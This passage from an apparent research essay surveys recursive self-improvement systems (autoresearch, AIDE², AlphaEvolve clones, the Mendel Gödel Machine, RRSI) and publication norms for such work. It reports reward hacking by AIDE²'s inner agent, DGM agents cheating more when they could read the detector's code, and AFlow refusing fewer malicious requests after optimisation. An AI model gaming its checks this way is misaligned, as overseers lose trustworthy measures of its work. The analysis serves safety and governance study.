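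Each experiment trains a small model for exactly five minutes. The program then measures validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards it and tries something else, as BestHub's *Can Self‑Iterating AI Agents Run on a Single GPU?* explains. The agent has no archive or population, so it always builds on the best version so far.

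Most of the 630 lines train the model. The loop is a few instructions in English, which a general coding agent that the user already has carries out. That agent never changes its own scaffold, and the small model it trains is not the model it runs on, so autoresearch is closer to The AI Scientist than to the DGM. But a large company could apply the same procedure to the training code for its next base model, which would be much closer to recursive self-improvement.

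freeCodeCamp reported, with some surprise, that the loop does work on a small nanochat model. Its gains need careful checking, though. Five-minute runs allow up to 96 experiments in an eight-hour night, so some of the edits that the agent keeps will be merely lucky. A setting that helps in the first five minutes of training may also be useless, or even harmful, in a run that lasts for weeks.

The program spread faster than anything else discussed here. It had 76,369 stars on GitHub about a month after the project began, according to SourcePulse's *autoresearch* page, and users had made 12,439 copies by 10 June 2026, according to legost.in's *autoresearch* entry. The same entry lists the licence as unknown, perhaps only because the catalogue found no licence file, but this uncertainty evidently deterred few users. One copy, fayerman-source's *autoresearch*, adapts the program to consumer graphics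 cards, since the original settings assume data-centre hardware.

Keeping the loop secret would protect very little. Karpathy could have kept his file private, but anyone who heard "let an agent edit the training code and keep what lowers the loss" could have typed that into a coding agent and had a rough version the same day. Secrecy would work only if it covered the idea itself, which was public long before 2026.

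### AIDE²: a result without a clear release

On 14 July 2026 the start-up Weco AI announced AIDE², which it presented as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. An inner agent does machine learning research and an outer loop rewrites that agent, according to the description of *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a talk by Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the outer loop went through seven versions in eight days without supervision. The result beat a scaffold that, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), experts had tuned by hand for two years.

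The outer loop scored each version on a measure that the inner agent could not see. Reward hacking by the inner agent fell from 63% to 34%, although nobody had set out to reduce it. If that holds up, hiding the score from the agent would be an easy precaution for anyone who runs such a loop. The result would also fit the DGM team's observation that agents cheated more when they could read the detector's code.

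Weco has released the first AIDE, which treats machine learning engineering as a search through possible programs, under the MIT licence as *AIDE ML*. It calls this a "reference build" for researchers. Weco also sells a hosted service that runs the search while customers test the candidates on their own machines, much like Google's arrangement. Neither is AIDE², and it is unclear whether Weco has published the outer loop, the seven versions or the logs of the run.

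The logs would be the most useful part, because the fall from 63% to 34% depends heavily on what Weco counted as reward hacking. Logs were also the most useful part in the tampering audit of the DGM and Hyperagents. Weco could publish its logs and keep the code private. It has already released the general design and the original agent, and reported that the method works. A capable team could probably build something similar from these, though nobody has yet shown that it would perform as well.

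### Why copying was so fast

The loop is simple, the AlphaEvolve paper is detailed, and strong base models are available to anyone who can pay for them. Any of these could explain why others copied AlphaEvolve so quickly. A company could slow copying by publishing less if the paper's detail made the difference, but it would have to restrict access to the models if their availability did.

There is good evidence that the loop is simple. Programmers had evolved code for decades, and Google DeepMind had published a similar but smaller system, FunSearch, in 2023. The DGM appeared in the same month as AlphaEvolve, after weeks of experiments, so its developers must have arrived at a similar loop independently. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods did as well as elaborate systems or better in every area it tested. On mathematical problems,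 the choice of search algorithm mattered far less than the range of programs the system could consider (the search space).

The paper clearly affected the timing, since Sharma built a system with the same four components in six days. It also showed that the method worked and gave people scores to aim for, which may have helped more than any technical detail. But a shorter paper would probably have delayed him by only days or weeks, because the details he copied, such as the comment markers, are easy to replace.

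Strong models seem to have been essential. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) includes runs of ShinkaEvolve on the circle problem with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The best run reached only 2.26, worse than the grid OpenEvolve had found by generation 100. The same kind of code had beaten AlphaEvolve when it used better models. In Google's own tests, AlphaEvolve also did worse when it could call only a small model. FunSearch, which used small models, needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

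A strong model isn't enough by itself, though. Wizwand's *Mathematical Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26* lists scores from February 2026, when much better models were available.

| System | Best score with GPT-5 | Best score with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.541 | 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.541 | 2.636 |
| AdaEvolve, a newer system | 2.636 | 2.636 |

OpenEvolve did worse here than in Sharma's run with early-2025 models, probably because these runs lacked his rewritten prompt, although other settings may have differed too. Memorization could also have raised some of the high scores, because solutions to this problem had been online for months and the newer models might have seen them in training.

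The evidence suggests that a simple loop and strong public models made copying possible, and that the paper led people to do it in May 2025 rather than some months later. People had tried the idea over the previous three years, but with weaker models the results were much less useful.

### How far the case against secrecy goes

The argument that withholding code is futile fits AlphaEvolve's loop well. Google withheld the code, but within about four months open versions were good enough to win contests and set records. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper, lists three open-source systems that came after AlphaEvolve. Withholding the code did keep outsiders from checking how many attempts the original needed or how often it failed.

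But AlphaEvolve is evidence about only one kind of secrecy, because Google withheld the code while publicizing the method, the results and the models it had used. Until then, Google had said nothing about the system. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the scheduling rule, which had been in use for over a year by May 2025, so Google had a working system by spring 2024 at the latest. Saying nothing therefore gave Google a head start of at least a year, compared with six days for withholding the code, or four months if the copy had to match the original's score. Some of that year reflects the weaker models of 2024, which would have held back any imitators. Even so, a company that wanted to slow others down would gain more from saying nothing than from publishing a paper without code.

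If a company stayed silent, governments and safety researchers would not know that it was using AI to speed up its own AI training, and they would have no results to question. Silence is also hard to maintain, because employees change jobs and companies like to advertise their successes.

In 2025 it made little practical difference that ShinkaEvolve arrived in September rather than May. If a future system could double a laboratory's rate of progress, a four-month delay might be long enough to prepare defences, or to give one company a lead that nobody could close.

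A system that retrains its own base model would also be much slower to copy. A rival would need the training data and a very large supply of chips, and could not rent an equivalent of either from a public service. The improvements such a system discovers are easier to guard than the loop that finds them, because a company can use a better training recipe internally for years without outsiders seeing it.

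## The Mendel Gödel Machine: how much ability released code adds

*Mendel Gödel Machine*, which a group of academics published with its code in August 2026, describes a system (MGM) that raised the share of Polyglot exercises Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 50.8% to 93.3% by editing only the scaffold. The Qwen model is open-weight and fairly small, with 35 billion parameters. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MGM's gains on other kinds of task were much smaller. So were most of the gains from RRSI, a similar system that Google released a month later and tested on stronger models.

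### Three ways of editing an agent

The MGM builds on two earlier releases. Its search method comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), whose code Wang and colleagues had made public, and its main agent file comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), according to a comment in the file. Both predecessors based each edit on the log of one failed task. A single log is poor evidence, because the agent may have failed for a reason specific to that task. The MGM uses the many other logs already in the archive.

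The Mendel Gödel Machine has three kinds of edit, named after terms from genetics. Clonal mutation, the old method, uses one agent and one failed task. In reaction-norm mutation, an agent compares its own logs from two different tasks and looks for a weakness that appears in both. Cross-lineage hybridization compares the logs of two agents from different branches that tried the same task. If only one of them solved it, the other works out what the successful agent did differently and writes a similar behaviour into its own code. When all three edits are possible, the system chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45%.

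One exercise, about whether queens on a chessboard can attack each other, shows how hybridization works. Agents 1 and 2 failed it. A descendant of agent 2 solved it after learning to treat the test files as a strict specification, including the wording of error messages. The system then showed a log of a successful attempt from that branch to agent 3, which had also failed. Agent 3's edited copy solved the exercise, although no code had passed between the branches.

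The MGM's developers support the idea with a simple model. An agent has 100 features, some of them faulty, and each task needs five particular features to work. After one failure there are five suspects, so if only one feature is faulty, a random guess finds it 20% of the time. Now suppose the agent fails two tasks because of the same fault. The suspects are the features that both tasks need, and their expected number is

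1 + (5 − 1)² / (100 − 1) ≈ 1.16.

A random guess among them finds the fault at least 86% of the time. That figure depends on both failures having the same cause, which an agent reading real logs can't be sure of. In simulations, the developers assumed a much smaller advantage, at most twice the old method's success rate. When they assumed no advantage, the MGM did about as well as the HGM.

### What the 93.3% measures

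The Polyglot search used 60 of the benchmark's 225 exercises, with a budget of 200 test runs and 24 edits. On those 60, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the HGM's best agent 77.9% and the MGM's 93.2%. The developers then froze the MGM's agent and ran it on the full benchmark, where it solved 210 exercises, or 93.3%. The headline comparison pairs a starting score on 60 exercises with a final score on 225, but this makes little difference. If the agent again solved about 56 of the search exercises, it solved about 154 of the other 165, which is also 93%, so it had not simply memorised the exercises it practised on.

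The starting agent failed 49.2% of the exercises and the evolved one failed 6.7%, so the scaffold edits removed 86% of the failures. This share is easier to compare across agents with different starting scores than the gain of 42.5 percentage points.

However, the starting agent was very crude. It asked the model for a solution in a single pass and submitted it without running any tests. Three successive edits produced the winning agent. The first added an instruction to read the existing code and tests before writing anything. The second made the agent list every required function, parameter and error message and check its solution against the list. The third made it run the tests and repair the code, up to five times.

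These are ordinary working habits for a programmer, and human engineers had built similar ones into coding agents long before. The 86% measures the agent's improvement from a poor starting point. Marginal risk depends on how much the release adds to the scaffolds people could already download, which that figure doesn't capture. The best available hint is the HGM team's comparison of its own evolved agent with a leading human-designed scaffold, in which the two performed almost equally well.

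The developers also report that their agent beat GPT-5 on Polyglot with about 117 times fewer parameters, based on an outside estimate of GPT-5's size. The comparison favors the small model because Polyglot normally allows a second attempt after the test errors appear, whereas the evolved agent could go through five rounds of testing and repair. Roesner and Kohno found that the DGM's Polyglot containers held the answers in their version history, so anyone who reruns the MGM should check whether it inherited that leak.

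It is also uncertain how much the new kinds of edit contributed. The search reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, so removing either one brought the result back to roughly the HGM's 77.9%. The developers acknowledge that cost limited how many independent searches they could run, and some of these differences could be luck.

In a separate search on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the MGM raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%. The HGM solved three fewer tasks, for a score of 73.3%. An appendix gives the MGM's result as 61.7%, which conflicts with the main table.

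### Results on unseen kinds of task

The 165 extra Polyglot exercises were new to the agent but of a familiar type. For a harder test, the developers ran the Polyglot-evolved scaffold on 60 tasks from each of two other benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, which has longer repairs in larger codebases, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The starting agent solved 10 Pro tasks and 25 Multilingual tasks. The evolved agent solved 16 and 33, and the HGM's scaffold solved 8 and 26.

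This pattern is common. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites three studies in which a loop tuned on one set of tasks transferred only partly to tasks it had never seen. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Google Cloud, tried to fix the problem in *RRSI*, short for regularized recursive self-improvement. In statistics, regularization means penalising complexity so that a model learns general patterns instead of quirks in its data.

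RRSI can change any part of the scaffold but has strict rules for which changes it keeps. In the coding search, a candidate could combine up to four edits in the early rounds but only one by the end, which made it easier to tell which edit had helped. The same model that proposed the changes also reviewed each one and rejected any that mentioned particular tasks or answers. The system treated a gain of three passes or fewer, out of 178 test runs, as possible noise. A candidate with a larger gain could use up to 10% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), plus another 25% for each additional pass. One early candidate gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens, and the system accepted it because its allowance was 10 + 7 × 25 = 185%.

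Xia and colleagues ran the coding search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works through a command line, and then tested the result on SWE-bench Verified without further changes. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model.

| System and base model | Benchmark | Used in search? | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot, 60 exercises | Yes | 50.8% | 93.2% | 86% |
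| MGM, Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 41.7% | 55.0% | 23% |
| MGM, Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Pro | No | 16.7% | 26.7% | 12% |
| RRSI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | 64.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| RRSI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | No | 76.8% | 79.0% | 9% |
| RRSI, Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | 74.2% | 80.2% | 23% |
| RRSI, Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | No | 82.0% | 83.8% | 10% |

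The last gain, equivalent to nine tasks in 500, is small but probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 4.0 points and a second, independent search reached 83.4%. *ModularRSI*, another released system, searched only on tasks outside the benchmark and raised a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 47.57% to 52.43%. That removes 9% of the failures, close to RRSI's results on SWE-bench.

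Xia and colleagues also ran RRSI and four rival methods on legal work, then tested the resulting scaffolds on three other benchmarks of office tasks. All four rivals gained more than RRSI on the legal tasks. On the other benchmarks, the starting scaffold averaged 39.7%, the rivals between 38.0% and 40.6%, and RRSI 43.6%. The rivals' scaffolds had become too closely fitted to the legal tasks. One had acquired a 730-word working method that began with an explanation of how strictly the legal benchmark graded documents. Another, which scored below the starting scaffold on the other benchmarks, had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to marked-up versions of a source document.

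The gain on the search tasks therefore does not reliably predict how much a downloader will benefit. Someone whose work resembles those tasks may benefit a great deal. For other work, the results above suggest that a good scaffold removes perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the failures, and less than a tenth on the office tasks. They also suggest that a badly overfitted scaffold can make performance worse.

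### Whether better models need scaffolds less

On the tasks used in the search, RRSI gained 14.1 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 6.0 with the stronger Opus 4.8. This fits the idea that scaffold gains shrink as base models improve, because a better model already avoids many of the mistakes a scaffold would catch. But on SWE-bench Verified, the gains were 2.2 and 1.8 points, and RRSI removed almost the same share of failures with each model. No scaffold could fix some of the remaining failures there, since OpenAI found serious faults in many of the tasks that its own model often failed.

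Very weak models benefit little for a different reason. A scaffold can prompt a model to check its work, but the model still has to interpret the results correctly. When Xia and colleagues gave the scaffold evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash to the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the smaller model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2% to 14.6%, a gain of about three tasks. Mid-capability models may therefore gain the most, because they can follow a better procedure but don't yet adopt one without being told to, though two papers are too few to establish this.

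The MGM's transfer gains are larger. Its developers evolved a scaffold on SWE-bench with Qwen, then ran it with two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, and V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. The test used the same 60 tasks as the search, so only the model was new. The DeepSeek models also ran with reasoning mode off, while Qwen ran with it on. That may explain why V4-Pro started so far behind a much smaller model, and some of its 30-point gain may come from the scaffold making it do planning and checking that it would otherwise have done in reasoning mode. The 96.9% score on Polyglot doesn't by itself separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

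Over a longer period, base models have contributed more than scaffolds. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) raised its score on some SWE-bench Verified tasks from 17% to 53%, and Sakana AI reported a similar gain for the DGM that year. A year later, Qwen3.6 solved 68.3% of the MGM's 60 tasks before the search had changed anything. The comparison is rough because the task samples and starting scaffolds differed. But a user who skipped self-improving agents and downloaded a newer model in 2026 would probably have had a better coder than one who kept the best evolved agent from 2025 and its old model.

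The RRSI table allows a similar comparison between models of the same period. After the search, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weaker model, beat the unimproved Opus 4.8 on the search's practice benchmark, Terminal-Bench, by 78.7% to 74.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which neither search had used, the improved scaffold closed less than half of the gap, and Gemini still trailed by 79.0% to 82.0%.

### Who could run the code, and what it costs

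The MGM costs much less to run than the DGM did. The Polyglot search took 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and the SWE-bench search took 96 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the Polyglot search would cost about $800 and the SWE-bench search about $1,900, compared with about $22,000 for the DGM's SWE-bench run. The MGM's developers had access to publicly funded computing centres in Germany, but a small company or a determined individual could afford to rent the chips.

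Using a finished scaffold is even cheaper, because the paper prints the edits that produced the best Polyglot agent, so a competent programmer could rebuild it without any search. The model also fits on one high-end gaming graphics card when stored at four bits per parameter, since its 35 billion parameters then take up 17.5 gigabytes. Either the compression or the smaller amount of text that such a card can handle at once might lower the scores.

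RRSI is more expensive to run as published. The legal search tested 32 candidates twice on each of 120 tasks, for a total of 7,680 runs. If each run used 1.56 million tokens, as the starting scaffold did, the search used about 12 billion tokens, which would cost $12,000 even at a dollar per million. The finished scaffold also costs more to use than the starting one because it needs 2.42 million tokens per run, so part of its advantage comes from extra computation.

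The licence and set-up place few restrictions on users. According to Le Fil IA's *Google Research publie RRSI en open source* (2026), a machine-written news summary, Google released the code under Apache 2.0. The code uses Opus 4.8 through Google's cloud by default, but users can choose any model supported by LiteLLM, a library that provides a common interface to many models.

A capable base model is the hardest part to replace, and a large model that is good at coding isn't necessarily enough. The MGM's developers repeated the SWE-bench search with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model specialised for code. Its score rose from 33.3% to only 41.7%. They attribute this to weaker general reasoning, since an agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful edit.

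Good tasks are scarce too. The loop needs many problems that a computer can score quickly and reliably, and programming exercises suit it unusually well. Evolving an agent to break into real systems would provide slower and less reliable feedback, and failed attempts might alert the victims. An attacker could use simulated networks instead, but the office benchmarks show how easily a scaffold overfits to its practice tasks.

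### Whether wider access is a danger

The main reassurance is that computing power still limits what ordinary users can do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could in its environment. The system did the whole job from a single prompt, and when asked to improve the result, it tried and tested various changes. The model was still poor, because training a good one takes far more computing power than a normal account provides. Conitzer thinks this limit may reassure people who don't want ordinary users to train very capable models.

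Ordinary users' limited computing power is only partly reassuring. Conitzer points out that AI companies have better internal models and far more computing power, so this limit doesn't restrain them. The limit also applies to training, and the MGM doesn't train anything. A user who edits a scaffold relies on a model that someone else has already trained. A small group without the computing power to build the next base model can therefore still get more out of the current one.

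People who worry about diffusion add that open-weight models can be run without any provider monitoring them. The MGM's developers ran their own copy of Qwen at the computing centres, so no AI company saw the requests made during the search or could refuse them. A company that rents out chips would normally know who was paying, but not what the model was writing.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, sees more danger in restriction than in openness. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Howard accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He argued that this widens an imbalance of power, and that recursive self-improvement should be opened up and democratised as much as possible. The MGM gives this position some support, because an academic group did useful work on self-improvement with a model that no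 company could take away, and others can now check the work.

Howard's argument is strongest where the main threat is a few companies pulling ahead of everyone else, and weaker for crimes that one person can commit, because giving the same tool to a thousand honest users doesn't stop the one who misuses it. The tool can still help honest users defend themselves, for example by finding and fixing security holes first. Whether attack or defence gains more from a better coding agent probably depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

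On present evidence, open-weight models matter more to this dispute than scaffold code. Someone misusing the MGM would have to rent a model and accept the provider's monitoring unless they had a capable open-weight model. If they had one, they could also build a decent scaffold from published ideas or download one designed by people. The released loop saves time and adds some ability, especially on tasks that are easy to practise. It would be a bigger concern if scaffolds evolved on one kind of task began to work equally well on others, which RRSI and the MGM are designed to achieve.

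### The dual-use statement and the sandbox

The MGM paper warns that, if someone removes the isolation, self-improving scaffolds can amplify "both beneficial coding assistance and harmful automation", including malicious software and attacks on vulnerable systems. The release is intended for research in a sandbox, and the paper discourages unrestricted use of the evolved scaffolds elsewhere. It also notes that a bad edit in a self-modifying agent can persist in its descendants, and calls for a new safety review before anyone connects such an agent to live systems.

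In the Mendel Gödel Machine experiments, the agents ran in containers with no network access and read-only mounts of the host's file system, so they could read the host's files but not change them. The containers still had to reach the server running the model, so "no network access" presumably means no internet access. This setup is sensible protection against accidents, and stricter than the original DGM experiments, which allowed limited network access. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, though, so a user who copies the setup should keep passwords and private keys out of the mounted folders.

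The sandbox protects much less against deliberate misuse. An agent can write malicious software inside a container, and the user can copy the file out. The statement's condition, that harm follows if someone removes the isolation, applies to an agent that attacks systems by itself but not to a person who uses the agent as a programming tool.

### Evidence of misuse

There is little evidence that attackers have benefited from released agent code. Conitzer considers it undeniable, after a number of hacking events, that current AI poses a significant cybersecurity risk. Conitzer also notes that people still disagree about how to divide the blame between the AI and those who instruct it. These remarks concern AI systems in general and don't single out public scaffolds, let alone self-improving ones. The papers on the DGM, the MGM and RRSI describe no attacks carried out with their code, but they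 appeared too early to record any.

Later reports might not settle the matter either. An attacker has no reason to name the scaffold, and an investigator who recovers malware may be unable to tell which agent helped write it. Even a long period without a confirmed case would be only weak evidence that nobody had misused the code.

Researchers could more easily find out whether gains on ordinary programming carry over to harmful tasks. The MGM's developers did not measure this. The nearest evidence is Shao and colleagues' finding that AFlow refused far fewer malicious requests after optimising its workflow on harmless programming problems, but this doesn't show that it had become better at writing malicious code.

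The MGM's edits could plausibly help with both legitimate and harmful work, since reading a specification closely and testing the result are useful for almost any program. A developer could measure the effect before release by giving the starting and evolved agents the same set of harmful requests in a sandbox, then counting refusals and working programs separately. This would take far less compute than the search that produced the evolved agent, and it would give a figure for that specific release instead of a general statement about dual use.

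## The ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement and the rules for publishing

Testing a new agent on harmful requests before release would take its developers little effort, but they have no strong reason to do it unless someone asks. Conferences are in a good position to ask, because machine learning researchers need conference papers to get jobs and grants. In April 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The workshop led to a public argument over whether researchers should treat this work like any other machine learning topic.

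### The workshop and its critics

The workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April. The online magazine Foom described it as a first formal workshop on the subject and reported that the organisers expected more than 500 people. Some of those involved had built systems discussed above. Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) team helped organise it. The workshop's website lists speakers including Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper, and Matej Balog, who worked on AlphaEvolve.

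In the official ICLR abstract, the organisers asked how to build "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". They divided the subject into five headings: which part of a system changes, when it changes, what drives the change, where the system operates, and how to show that it has improved. None of the five is safety, although the abstract mentions governing the loops. The workshop's own website adds a sixth heading, "alignment, security, and safety". Its examples are stability over long periods and the risk of regressions, or updates that break something that used to work. These are closer to ordinary reliability than to misuse or loss of control.

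David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy that this is happening". He complained that the field was treating RSI like an obscure mathematics problem and ignoring what it might do to society. Morning Answer Chicago headlined its interview write-up, *David Krueger on AI*, with the blunter objection that RSI is an insane thing that no one should be doing.

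Foom also asked the organisers why their proposal and website had said so little about safety. Mingchen Zhuge, the main contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer, since nobody wants AI to get out of control. But Zhuge thought RSI was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. Zhuge said research on RSI safety would be "very welcome". The organisers may have added the sixth heading in response to this exchange, or it may already have been there.

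Zhuge was right that the field is at an early stage, at least for published systems, and the 2026 surveys support this. But that may not be a reason to wait, because rules are easier to introduce before hundreds of groups have settled into their habits. A longer safety section would not have satisfied Krueger, who objects to the research itself.

Many other researchers share the worry, if not the conclusion. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites a study in which Krueger and two colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Some people who work on self-improving AI also take the danger seriously. Clune, for example, has written an essay called *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

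### What the workshop accepted and required

ICLR's *Accepted Papers* page for the workshop lists 110 papers, and most of the titles describe ways to make a system better at something, from clinical reasoning to robot control. Judging by the titles, three are plainly about safety. One covers reward hacking in self-improving code agents, another proposes safeguards for alignment during recursive self-improvement, and the third tests how well models' safety training withstands tampering. A few others, on social bias or on making models forget things, would count under a broader definition of safety. Papers on other topics, such as coding agents, may also discuss safety at length.

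A talk listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) presented PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can automate post-training, the stage of training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent that did this well would change model weights, which the DGM does not do.

The workshop's submission rules dealt mainly with honesty. Authors had to disclose their funding. They could not submit AI-generated papers, but they could include AI-generated demonstrations and experiments if they labelled them as such. The rules did not cover how to contain an agent or whether to release its code. Stricter rules might not have achieved much, because the workshop was non-archival, meaning acceptance did not count as formal publication, and because authors could post their papers and code online whatever the organisers decided.

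### What the main conferences ask

The rules for ICLR's main conference are only slightly more demanding. In 2026 ICLR required every author to read and acknowledge a code of ethics. It recommended an ethics statement of up to a page for papers that raise concerns, including "potentially harmful insights", but let authors decide whether to include one. It was stricter about the use of AI in writing papers. Authors who hid a language model's significant role risked rejection without review, and for 2027 ICLR requires a section on AI use.

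ICML, another leading conference, expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods. Its *Research Ethics* page also says that some risks "need not be addressed comprehensively", particularly those from general-purpose methods that people apply in unforeseeable or speculative ways. That exemption is sensible for most papers, since the inventor of a faster training method can't list everything people might train, but it suits self-improving agents badly. The self-improvement loop is general-purpose by design, and runaway improvement is still speculative, so an author could reasonably skip the risks of either. However, it is easy to foresee someone replacing the benchmark with a score for breaking into computers, and that risk deserves at least a paragraph.

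NeurIPS has the strictest rules. Its handbook requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact (NeurIPS, 2026). Under its code of ethics, models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should also come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. In serious cases, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status.

The same handbook encourages authors to submit code and asks for enough information to reproduce the results. These aims can conflict, but NeurIPS leaves some room. Under its checklist guidance, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution. Authors whose model is closed can give other researchers limited access. A team that wanted to withhold a self-improving agent could therefore still publish there, although it might have to argue that its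 contribution was the method and not the program.

### SpecForge and the question on safeguards

In question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification. The guidance suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters, but notes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers don't need them.

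In October 2026, Cheng, Chen and colleagues answered "not applicable" in *SpecForge* and wrote that "the paper poses no such risks." Out of context, the answer looks careless, because the paper's subtitle begins "Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents" and its code is public.

SpecForge improves written descriptions of what each function in a program does. An agent writes code from the descriptions alone, tests it, and revises a description when its function fails. The revised descriptions guide the next attempt. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the system reached a 94.9% solve rate on its benchmark. The search procedure stays fixed, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the recursion does not extend to the improver. SpecForge would not qualify under the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to get better at making improvements.

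In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues also wrote that better coding agents could make it easier to produce software at scale, "including in harmful settings", but they judged the effects to be much like those of existing coding tools. The wording of their checklist answer comes from the form, which defines "not applicable" to mean that the paper poses no such risks.

The question is a bigger problem than their answer because it covers only data and models, and a scaffold is neither. A team that trained no model and published no risky dataset could release a much more capable self-improving agent and still truthfully give the same answer.

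Other developers have been more forthcoming. The paper on the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) includes a dual-use statement that mentions malicious software, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the DGM paper that stronger coding agents could be dual-use. These statements are more informative than "not applicable", but all three teams put their code online, so it is hard to see how the extra candour changed the releases. A more useful question would cover what the agent can edit, what contains it by default, and how its performance on harmful tasks compares with the starting agent's.

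### GPT-2, software flaws and bird flu

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. The company chose on its own to hold back the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages, ending with the full model in November. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what others did in the meantime. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, so that people could study how to defend against it. The team published Grover's code but at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who emailed to ask. OpenAI's staged release delayed easy access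 by some months, but nobody can say with confidence whether the delay prevented harm.

OpenAI borrowed the idea of "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it is a much older practice. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and keeps the details from the public while the maker prepares a patch, often for about a month. The finder decides when to publish, and by then users can protect themselves. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, says this practice is difficult to copy. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows, but a method for making realistic fake videos exploits human eyesight, so there is no obvious person to warn. Researchers who work on detecting fakes might want advance notice, but someone would have to check that they really are researchers.

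The H5N1 dispute concerned something more dangerous than either. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, so the decision rested with the journals and the researchers. Flu scientists paused such experiments for about a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its advice, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. Partial publication had been difficult partly because nobody had a working system for giving the omitted methods to scientists who legitimately needed them. The dispute didn't settle what biologists should publish. In 2018, as the Partnership on AI recounts,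 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox despite warnings that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

The bird flu case is the closest to what critics of RSI research want, since outsiders reviewed specific papers before publication and scientists agreed to pause their work. But research on self-improving agents has none of the advantages of that case, which involved two papers, few laboratories able to do the work, and a board that already existed.

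### When publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing such cases by asking whether publishing a result gives more help to people who want to misuse the technology or to people trying to prevent misuse.

Publishing a result helps attackers most when they could not have found it themselves but can understand and apply it. It helps them less if they also need scarce equipment or skills. Defenders benefit most when the result is new to them, enough people will work on a solution, and the solution is effective and easy to distribute.

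Software flaws usually do well on these measures. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, a patch can remove it completely, and automatic updates carry the patch to millions of machines. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and knew of no complete remedy short of replacing the whole lock system. Publication warned the owners, but many could not afford to act on the warning.

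Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security, and that AI researchers had borrowed that field's arguments too readily. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued, by analogy with computer security, that they called for more openness.

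They also reject one of the most common defences of publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, every result gets published, including those most groups would have preferred to withhold. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as faster science and economic growth, so a release that fails their test might still be worthwhile.

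### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

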